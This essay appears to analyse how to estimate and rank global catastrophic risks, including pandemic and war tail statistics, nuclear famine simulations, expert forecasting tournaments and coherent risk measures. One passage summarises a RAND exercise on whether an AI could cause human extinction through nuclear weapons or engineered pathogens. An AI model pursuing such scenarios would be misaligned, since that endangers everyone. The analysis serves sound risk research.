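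Cirillo and Taleb reply that such errors have little effect on the tail index. They made 10,000 copies of the pandemic data, varying each toll at random by up to 20%, and *ξ* stayed above 1 in all of them. It also stayed above 1 when they deleted up to seven epidemics at random. For wars, they drew 100,000 random samples from the data, and *ξ* fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of them. Marani and colleagues varied their figures by 50% and still found a fat tail.

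This robustness arises because a common estimator of *ξ* averages the logarithms of the ratios between the tolls of large events and the threshold. With 25 events, overstating one toll tenfold raises *ξ* by only about 0.09. Overstating every toll by the same factor doesn't change *ξ* if the threshold is scaled by that factor too, because the ratios stay the same.

The reply is weaker against errors that all go in the same direction. If chroniclers exaggerated the worst disasters more than the lesser ones, the tail would look fatter than it was, and independent random changes to each figure would not reveal this. An allowance of 20% is also small compared with the ranges in Cirillo and Taleb's table, which gives 17 to 100 million deaths for the Spanish flu. Covid-19 entered their data in April 2020 at 133,500 deaths, below the threshold for the fit. By mid-2021 the count had passed 3.5 million.

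Analysts must also choose whether to adjust death tolls for population growth. Scaled to today's population, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 2.7 billion. Clauset objects that rescaling wars this way assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, for which he sees little evidence. The adjustment only lowers the tail index for wars from 0.67 to 0.63, but it multiplies the death toll of the worst recorded pandemic by nearly 20.

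### Events centuries apart

A harder objection is that the plague of Athens and Covid-19 may not belong in the same distribution. Medicine, travel, weapons and states have all changed since antiquity, so the frequency of past disasters might be a poor guide to the frequency of future ones.

Cirillo and Taleb answer that they treat conflicts in different centuries as independent events with different causes, not as products of a single process. When they restricted the data to 1500–2015, the tail index was 0.71, close to the figure for the full two millennia. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb argues that anyone who sets the general statistics aside needs "some real reason" to think the present case is different.

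Independence resolves only part of the objection. Wars can be unrelated to one another and still become rarer or less deadly over time, but a forecast from pooled data assumes that the next century will resemble the mixture of past ones. There are reasons to think it could be safer or more dangerous than that. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in Roman Italy could not have affected Australia, whereas a modern one could spread everywhere.

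For wars, the strongest evidence of change concerns the period since 1950. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes, not only those in the extreme tail, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better in the distribution. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that Clauset's data understate the decline. His data set includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Using a broader list of 252 conventional wars since 1800, they found a dramatic fall in the rate of new wars after 1950.

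Clauset's results do not rule this out. He had few large wars to work with, and he says his analysis can exclude a dramatic change but not a modest one. A lower rate of conventional wars would reduce the expected harm from war in proportion, if their sizes stayed the same. We could infer little from it about how far a war between nuclear powers might escalate, since none of the wars in these data sets was a nuclear exchange.

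Marani and colleagues deal with the problem for epidemics by separating severity from frequency. They use one distribution of intensity but let the rate of new epidemics change over time, as it did by a factor of nine. An epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would occur every 91 years on average at the rate around 1918, and every 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate. A model with a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods.

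### What a finite population does to the average

No epidemic or war can kill more people than there are, so the true mean number of deaths is finite whatever the tail index. This makes the mean computable, but very sensitive to the index. The mean equals the area under the exceedance curve, an identity that *Pandemic risk*, a study of the expected losses from influenza, also uses. For a Pareto distribution in which any toll above a cap *H* counts as *H*, the area is

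*m* × [1 + ((*H*/*m*)<sup>1−*a*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *a*)].

With a minimum of one million deaths and a cap of eight billion, the results are:

| Tail index | Mean without a cap | Mean with the cap | Chance that an event reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 million | 3.0 million | 1 in 716,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 million | 6.9 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 15.6 million | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.62 | infinite | 78 million | 1 in 260 |

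The capped mean more than doubles when the tail index falls from 1.1 to 0.9, a difference too small for most historical records to detect. The range within one standard error of the pandemic estimate is much wider, from 0.47 to 0.91, and across it the capped mean in this example falls from about 220 million to 15 million. The level of the cap matters less. Doubling it to 16 billion raises the mean by 4% at an index of 1.1 and by 31% at 0.62.

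Cirillo and Taleb build the cap into their method. Before fitting the curve, they convert each death toll with a formula that barely changes tolls far below the world's population but stretches those close to it towards infinity. With a population of 7.7 billion, 137.5 million deaths become about 139 million, while 3.85 billion become 5.3 billion. They fit the tail to the converted figures, which can have an infinite mean, then convert back to get a finite "shadow mean". For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. For wars, with tolls rescaled to the 2015 population, it is 36.9 million, compared with 17.7 million. Raising the cap for wars from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

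These estimates are better than the raw averages if the curve holds beyond the largest event on record, but no data can test that part of the curve. Clauset's power law, extended to a war with a billion battle deaths (sixty times the toll of the Second World War), gives a chance of about 5% per century. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extrapolates in the same way from biological and chemical attacks, using a model it labels "naive". The model assumes an index of 0.5, one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that an attack with over five billion deaths leads to extinction, and it gives an annual extinction risk of roughly one in 700,000. Even the largest attacks used to estimate such an index are millions of times smaller than the one it is meant to describe. The power law doesn't account for the possibility that a weapon or pathogen might run out of people it can reach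 long before killing that many, or might cross a point beyond which society collapses.

### From a fat tail to a ranking

A tail index below 1 is not enough to make a hazard a global priority, because the index describes the shape of the tail and not its scale. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents and 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but Alberta's firefighting costs are not a global risk on the scale of nuclear war. An index above 1 can also make a hazard look less serious than it is. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) reports that deaths from extreme climate events have a fat tail but a finite mean, and the largest toll in its data is 20,089. Those deaths occurred in a climate close to today's, so the data include no example of six degrees of warming, for which economists have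 derived an infinite expected loss by a different argument.

The records of pandemics and wars support paying much more attention to the tail than the average past event would suggest. They do not support ranking the two by their maximum, which is the same for both. Their tail indices, about 0.62 and 0.67, are also much too close to tell apart, given the standard errors. The records are more informative about thresholds that past events have reached. In Clauset's model, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century. With an interval of 400 years, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu, which would now kill about 46 million people a year, has a 22% chance per century. War ranks first by these two thresholds, though they are not equally severe.

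That order is also fragile, for reasons unrelated to the worst case. If wars have become less frequent since 1950, the first figure would be lower. Marani and colleagues estimate that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the interval to 127 years and raise the second figure to 55%. Better evidence on either trend would help settle the order more than knowing the largest toll each risk could reach.

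## Estimating the tail from models and expert judgement

No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out nuclear war, no known pandemic has come from an engineered pathogen, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. These events have no record to fit a curve to, and their absence so far is only weak evidence that they are unlikely. Statisticians use a "rule of three": if something hasn't happened in *n* years, they can be 95% confident that its yearly probability is below 3/*n*. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without killing a tenth of humanity, so the rule puts the yearly chance of that below 3.7%. A 3.7% yearly chance would still make such a disaster 94% likely by 2100. Analysts therefore turn to simulations, written scenarios and expert judgement.

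### Simulating a nuclear famine

A simulation replaces the missing record with a chain of calculations. For famine after a nuclear war, the chain runs from the number of warheads to the fires they start, the soot that rises into the upper atmosphere, the sunlight it blocks, the crops that fail and the people who starve. An influential simulation from 2022 linked a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. These are four of its six levels of soot:

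| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia. Famine accounts for nearly all the deaths. Even in the largest war, the explosions alone kill about 5% of the 6.7 billion people in the model, and the famine leaves around a billion survivors. The simulation supports a death toll in the billions, but not extinction. It estimates only the harm each war would cause, so the probability of the war has to come from another source.

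The famine figures depend heavily on how people produce and share food. The simulation assumes that international trade in food stops, that stocks run out in the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Half of the grain that now feeds livestock goes to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at a survival ration, and the rest get nothing. With 47 million tonnes of soot, these assumptions leave 2.5 billion people without food. In the same model, there is enough food for everybody at that level of soot if people eat all the livestock grain, waste nothing and share food equally across the world. Nobody expects such cooperation after a nuclear war, but the range from zero to 2.5 billion comes entirely from assumptions about human behaviour.

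The amount of soot is also in dispute. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, lists uncertainties at every step, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. These uncertainties multiply, so if four successive steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be 16 times too high or too low. The committee found that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely, and it proposed 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war. It did no modelling of its own, and concluded that the combined uncertainties prevent precise estimates for any given war. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the message at the launch was to pay less attention to extreme cases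 and more to the range of possible outcomes.

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that university and civilian government scientists mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their conclusions. Others suspect the opposite bias, because many nuclear winter researchers have campaigned for arms control. Neither suspicion helps to establish how high soot rises. Recent forest fires in Canada and Australia sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months, so the mechanism is real. But they produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table.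 A United Nations panel is due to publish a new assessment in 2027.

### Writing scenarios

When nobody can model the whole chain of events, analysts can still describe specific ways a disaster might happen and look for the point where each one fails. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes such an exercise at the RAND Corporation. Vermeer's team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They assessed only whether it could succeed, leaving aside whether it would want to.

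Nuclear weapons probably could not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the farmland. The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover, but the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality.

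This work is useful for finding obstacles, and it corrects the assumption that any global catastrophe could easily lead to extinction. It gives no probabilities, though, so "plausible" might mean one in ten or one in a million. It also covers only the threats the team chose to examine.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to get from scenarios to numbers. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would then start again. The separation matters because detail makes a story more convincing while making it less probable, since every added detail is something else that has to happen. In a simple version of their model, the total loss over a period *t* is

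*X*(*t*) = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>,

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If the sizes of the losses don't depend on how many there are, the expected loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. Estimating either quantity requires some idea of what the events are. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of writing moves some from the last group into the second.

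The proposal's precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that would spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive. This supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate the losses from an attack but not its probability. For AI, the probability is at least as hard to estimate as the losses.

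### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get the probabilities directly was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on questions that resolved within about two years. They made individual forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. A *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. *Extinction* included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

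The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so they paid participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts, called *reciprocal scoring*, and partly for writing persuasive arguments. These are the median forecasts for 2100. For each risk, the experts are the specialists in that field.

| Risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
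|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for all causes together, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%.

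The superforecasters' ranking depends on the choice of threshold. They rank nuclear war first for catastrophe, at almost twice the figure for AI, but they rank AI first for extinction, at five times the figure for nuclear war. The order changes because they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to end in extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that they put that chance at roughly 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war.

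Neither threshold settles which risk has the higher expected death toll, because the tournament did not collect forecasts of how many people a typical catastrophe would kill. Suppose every catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people. On the superforecasters' medians, AI's expected toll is 1.75% × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion, or about 44 million, and nuclear war's is 37 million. But if such catastrophes kill more than about 1.1 billion people on average, nuclear war has the higher expected toll. The famine simulation puts the toll of a large war well above that, so the ranking by expected harm could depend on how a dispute about soot is resolved.

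According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, disagreement about nuclear winter was a major reason why participants' forecasts differed. Participants also started from different historical rates. Most took the rate of nuclear catastrophe as zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

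For natural disease, participants had a longer record but chose to discount it. Teams usually started from a rate that implied a 20–24% chance that a disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years by 2100. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the final medians were 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for experts, and that the most common reason for going lower was modern medicine.

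The figures for engineered pathogens are the weakest. The organisers feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven biology experts completed the second survey. Their 1% for extinction is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear war, but the superforecasters put nuclear war well above engineered pathogens. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), rated the risk from engineered pathogens 33 times as high as that from nuclear war, though he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. All of them ranked AI first for the worst outcomes, but they disagreed about second place.

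The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may reflect general temperament. Such a tendency makes the absolute numbers less reliable but affects the ranking of the risks less.

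Few people changed their minds during the months of argument. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. Among the AI experts who ranked in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts, but that group had only five members. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that the superforecasters did well on this measure mainly by predicting each other's forecasts, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

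### How the forecasts have held up

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

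Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that assumed current trends would continue. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's extinction figures.

The underestimate of AI progress still matters, because the forecasts of extinction depended on expectations of that progress. The closing survey asked participants to assume that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Anyone who now thinks such systems are more likely by 2070 than the participants did in 2022 has reason to adjust the forecasts upwards.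 The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its figures are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

Later estimates have not converged. In a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A survey published in 2024 covered 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad.

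Some individuals have given even higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anderson (2026) notes in *Is The World Ending?* that this is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole century. The Lancet Commission of October 2026 also relied on those older figures. Anderson also cites a 20% chance of "annihilation" from Elon Musk and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the latter need not mean extinction. Such statements show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they are a poor basis for a ranking because nobody asks the same people for comparable figures on pandemics and nuclear war.

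### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Very small estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

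where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. A published estimate supplies only P(*X* | *A*). When that number is tiny, the second half of the sum can be much larger than the first.

Take the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Published estimates for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State went as low as one in 50 million. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument behind that figure contains a serious error, and that the chance of disaster would then be one in 1,000. The sum is

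0.00000002 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, fifty times the published figure. The possibility of error contributes more than the original estimate unless the chance of disaster, given an error, is below one in 50,000. Published estimates for this collider in fact differed by a factor of 500, so at least some of them must have been badly off.

Careful calculations sometimes fail. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about six megatons but got fifteen, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react.

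The argument applies equally to judgement. The superforecasters' median estimate for the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. If there was a 1% chance that their reasoning was unsound, and a 0.1% chance of extinction in that case, the total probability was about eleven in a million. Their record on AI progress suggests that the chance of unsound reasoning was higher than 1%.

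The possibility of error matters much less for larger estimates. A 4% forecast could be too low or too high, and the two possibilities partly cancel. An estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, so allowing for error nearly always raises it. The weak point of this method is that P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of the disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is itself a guess. When an argument that something is safe fails, the thing is usually still perfectly safe, and choosing a large value for this term can make any invented danger look serious.

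### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures. They say a probability can be based on similar past events, as when an insurer counts claims, on a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path, or on personal judgement. There are no similar events and no such theory for extinction by AI, so only personal judgement is left. In their view, expressing that judgement as a percentage makes it seem more authoritative than it is. Vermeer was also sceptical that such forecasts help policymakers.

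Good results on ordinary questions do not remove the difficulty. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the error. If the event does not happen, someone who said 1% loses 0.0001 points and someone who said 0.01% loses almost nothing. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a very large number of comparable questions, yet a hundredfold difference is easily enough to change the ranking of the risks in the tournament.

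Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about small probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a small fraction of the effect would exceed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

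One argument for using expert estimates is that governments have to judge the risk whether or not they state a figure. Doing nothing about AI makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing useful can be done, and a number lets others challenge that view. This argument is sound, but it justifies a range rather than a single figure, which some decision rules for unknown probabilities don't need. Another argument is that pooling forecasts improves them. On the questions that had resolved, the group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But those were short-term questions about matters such as benchmarks and stockpiles, and nobody knows whether pooling helps as much with forecasts of extinction.

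The objection therefore counts strongly against any ranking that depends on whether AI's figure is 0.4% or 3%, but less strongly against the claim that the risk deserves attention, which most of the estimates support even though they differ. Both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing extinction risks, although the superforecasters thought extinction from AI by 2100 very unlikely.

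### Limits set by evidence and by imagination

These methods set firmer limits on the worst case for some hazards than for others. For nuclear war, analysts can count the warheads, estimate the fuel in cities and compare the soot with past eruptions and impacts. They have no comparable facts about a future AI. The tournament's teams suggested that one might use nanobots, engineered diseases or technologies that nobody has yet invented, and no evidence can rule out the last of these. A ranking by largest possible harm therefore favours the hazards that people understand least. More research on nuclear winter might lower nuclear war's place in the ranking even if the world had become no safer.

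The RAND exercise shows the same asymmetry. In its scenarios, nuclear warheads, which the team could count, did not kill everyone, but a combination of pathogens that the team had to imagine came close. Pathogens reproduce and warheads do not, which explains part of the difference. But no one has shown that the required combination of pathogens can exist, let alone reach every isolated community. To meet the tournament's definition of extinction, it would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive.

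An assumption of this kind can be hard to see in a mathematical model. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing power, crosses a critical level, after which the damage jumps. Perrier derives a generalised Pareto tail by assuming that damage can grow without limit once the system crosses that level. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the same shape of tail to 25 recorded epidemics. Perrier's model uses no data, so its tail index can't be ranked against theirs.

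Allowing for model error can widen the gap between two risks if a long record limits the error for only one of them. Suppose every risk in the tournament has a 1% chance that its analysis is unsound, and a 10% chance of extinction if it is. That adds about 0.1 percentage points to each of the superforecasters' figures, and AI's lead over natural pathogens falls from about 200-fold to less than fivefold. But this addition is too large for natural pathogens. The long survival of the genus *Homo* implies a yearly extinction risk from all natural causes of less than one in 870,000, which is under 0.01% between now and 2100. Modern travel and dependence on trade may make that record somewhat less reassuring, but it still limits how wrong the forecast can be. AI has no such record, so the full allowance still applies to it, and the gap widens again.

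Missing evidence can justify a higher probability than we would otherwise assign, but ranking risks by maximum harm goes too far by treating the absence of a known limit as proof that there isn't one. One safeguard is to separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that it ends in extinction, as the tournament's two thresholds allow, and to state the evidence for each. For nuclear war, most of the doubt about whether it would end in extinction concerns soot and food, which scientists can study. For AI, estimates of both chances rest largely on argument.

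The opposite error, which Carpenter and colleagues call the "Lucretius problem", is to mistake the worst event so far for the worst possible one. It leads people to rank some hazards too low and leave others out, because a danger that nobody has imagined gets no estimate. Pamlin and Armstrong tried to allow for this in 2015 by reserving one of their twelve places for "unknown consequences".

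## Choosing a number to summarise each risk

To rank hazards, an analyst has to reduce each one's severity distribution to a single number, such as the expected harm, the maximum, the exceedance probability or the tail mean.

A fifth measure, the *percentile*, is the toll that a hazard will stay at or below with a chosen probability. If the 98th percentile is 200 million deaths, there is at least a 98% chance that the hazard kills no more than that. Banks call this measure *value at risk*. It is the inverse of the exceedance probability, because the ranker chooses the probability and finds the toll.

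### Seven rankings of four risks

Applied to the four invented risks, these measures give the following results. All the tolls are deaths by 2100.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 150 million | 60 million | 40 million | 8 million | A, B, C, D |
| 98th percentile | 200 million | 600 million | 0 | 0 | B, A, then C and D tied |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 200 million | 600 million | 800 million | 160 million | C, B, A, D |
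| Mean of the worst 1% | 200 million | 600 million | 4 billion | 800 million | C, D, B, A |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 200 million | 600 million | 4 billion | 8 billion | D, C, B, A |
| Maximum | 200 million | 600 million | 4 billion | 8 billion | D, C, B, A |
| Chance of at least a billion deaths | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | C, D, then A and B tied |

The 98th percentile puts C and D at zero because each has more than a 98% chance of killing nobody. Doubling C's toll would not change this result. The tail mean does include these rare deaths. For D, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 0.1% in which everyone dies and another 4.9% in which nobody dies, so the average is 8 billion × 0.1 ÷ 5, or 160 million.

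The tail mean equals expected harm when it covers the worst 100% of cases, and it approaches the maximum harm as that fraction, the cut-off, shrinks. As the cut-off falls, the four risks pass through seven different orders, with D overtaking A at 4%, B at 1.3% and C at 0.2%. The choice of cut-off therefore determines the ranking, yet few published rankings of global risks come with a reason for their cut-off. C ranks first at every cut-off between 0.2% and 6.7%, so someone who can justify that range, but no single value within it, can still justify putting C first.

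A cut-off such as the worst 1% also needs a stated period, because the ranking can depend on it. Suppose the chances of B, C and D, and the deaths from A, are spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100. The mean of the worst 1% of individual years is then about 85 million deaths for B, 54 million for C, 11 million for D and under 3 million for A, which gives the order B, C, D, A. The worst 1% of outcomes over the whole period to 2100 gives C, D, B, A. Expected harm gives the same order for individual years as for the whole period.

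### Coherent measures

Mathematicians working on finance have proposed consistency conditions for such measures. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, listed four and called a measure "coherent" if it meets them all. Written for harms, with *ρ*(*X*) standing for the number that a measure assigns to hazard *X*, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: if *X* never does more harm than *Y*, whatever happens, then *ρ*(*X*) ≤ *ρ*(*Y*).
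- Translation invariance: adding a certain harm *c* raises the measure by exactly *c*, so *ρ*(*X* + *c*) = *ρ*(*X*) + *c*.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every possible harm by a positive number *k* multiplies the measure by *k*, so *ρ*(*kX*) = *kρ*(*X*).
- Subadditivity: two hazards together never measure more than the sum of their separate measures, so *ρ*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *ρ*(*X*) + *ρ*(*Y*).

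Percentiles fail subadditivity. Suppose that two independent hazards each have a 1.5% chance of killing four billion people and a 98.5% chance of killing nobody. The 98th percentile for each is zero deaths. The chance that both are harmless is 0.985 × 0.985, or about 97%, which is below 98%, so the 98th percentile for the pair is four billion. A government with a separate ministry for each hazard would receive two reports of zero, although it faced about a 3% chance of losing half of humanity or more. The tail mean avoids this problem. In the worst 2% of cases, each hazard alone averages three billion deaths and the pair averages just over four billion, well below the six billion that subadditivity allows.

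*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, defends percentiles by arguing that they are subadditive in most practical applications. It concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt anything more complicated. That may be true of ordinary investments, whose losses come in all sizes, but many global risks are close to all or nothing, like the two hazards above. Percentiles can also fail to be subadditive when tails are very fat. If two independent hazards follow the same power law, their combined toll is about twice as likely to exceed a very high level as the toll from one of them. An extreme percentile of the combined toll is then about 2<sup>1/*a*</sup> times the percentile for one hazard, where *a* is the tail index. Subadditivity allows at most a factor of two. The factor is 1.6 at an index of 1.5, but about three at 0.62, the estimate for epidemics,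 at least until the tolls approach the world's population.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) recommended the tail mean, which they called expected shortfall, as a coherent replacement for the percentile that nearly all banks were using. Regulators later moved towards it too, and Wang and Zitikis (2020) judged it the most important risk measure in banking. The tail mean must be defined carefully when many outcomes are equal. C's 95th percentile is zero, so averaging every outcome at or above it averages the whole distribution and gives 40 million deaths instead of 800 million. The coherent version includes only enough of the zero outcomes to make up the worst 5%.

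The tail mean has drawbacks too. It depends on the part of the distribution with the least evidence, so an error in the tail index affects it much more than it affects most percentiles. It is also infinite whenever expected harm is infinite, while a percentile is always finite.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure equals the highest expected harm across some set of probability distributions. For expected harm, the set contains only the analyst's own distribution. For the maximum, it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, including one that makes the worst outcome certain. For the mean of the worst 1%, it contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the analyst thinks it is. D's 0.1% probability can then rise to 10%, and 10% of eight billion is the 800 million in the table.

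Choosing the worst 1% as the cut-off treats every hazard as though the estimated probability of its worst outcomes might be a hundred times too low, and a ranker can argue about whether that is reasonable. It might be for AI, where estimates rest largely on argument, but it is hard to justify for natural pandemics, given how long humanity has survived them. Using a single cut-off for all hazards ignores this difference in the evidence.

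### What coherence does not guarantee

The maximum meets all four conditions. If one hazard never does more harm than another, its maximum can't be higher, and the largest total from two hazards can't exceed the sum of their largest tolls. Adding the same harm to every outcome raises the maximum by that amount, and multiplying every harm by a positive number multiplies the maximum by that number. But none of the conditions requires a measure to depend on probability, so the maximum meets them even though it gives the same score to every hazard that could cause extinction.

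Using the maximum also leads to absurd conclusions about prevention. Suppose a shelter would certainly keep 1,000 people alive if D occurred, and a treaty would cut D's probability by 99.9%. The shelter lowers the maximum from 8 billion deaths to 7,999,999,000, while the treaty leaves it at 8 billion, so by this measure only the shelter does any good. In expected deaths, the shelter saves one life and the treaty nearly eight million. (If the 1,000 survivors could rebuild humanity, the shelter would be worth far more, but the maximum would not reflect that either unless the ranker added future lives to the toll.) Most work on nuclear war, pandemics and AI aims to make disaster less likely, and judged by the maximum, all of it would be worth nothing unless it eliminated the risk completely.

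Coherence is therefore a reason against using percentiles, but it doesn't help us choose between expected harm, the tail mean and the maximum. These three measures can rank the four invented risks in opposite orders.

### Worst cases in alignment research

AI safety researchers face a smaller version of this choice when they report how a system behaves. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, should bound and report worst cases instead of averages. Navaie is concerned that the 0.1% of cases in which a system fails could include a catastrophe, even though most AI researchers would consider a 99.9% success rate excellent. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail a thousand times a day.

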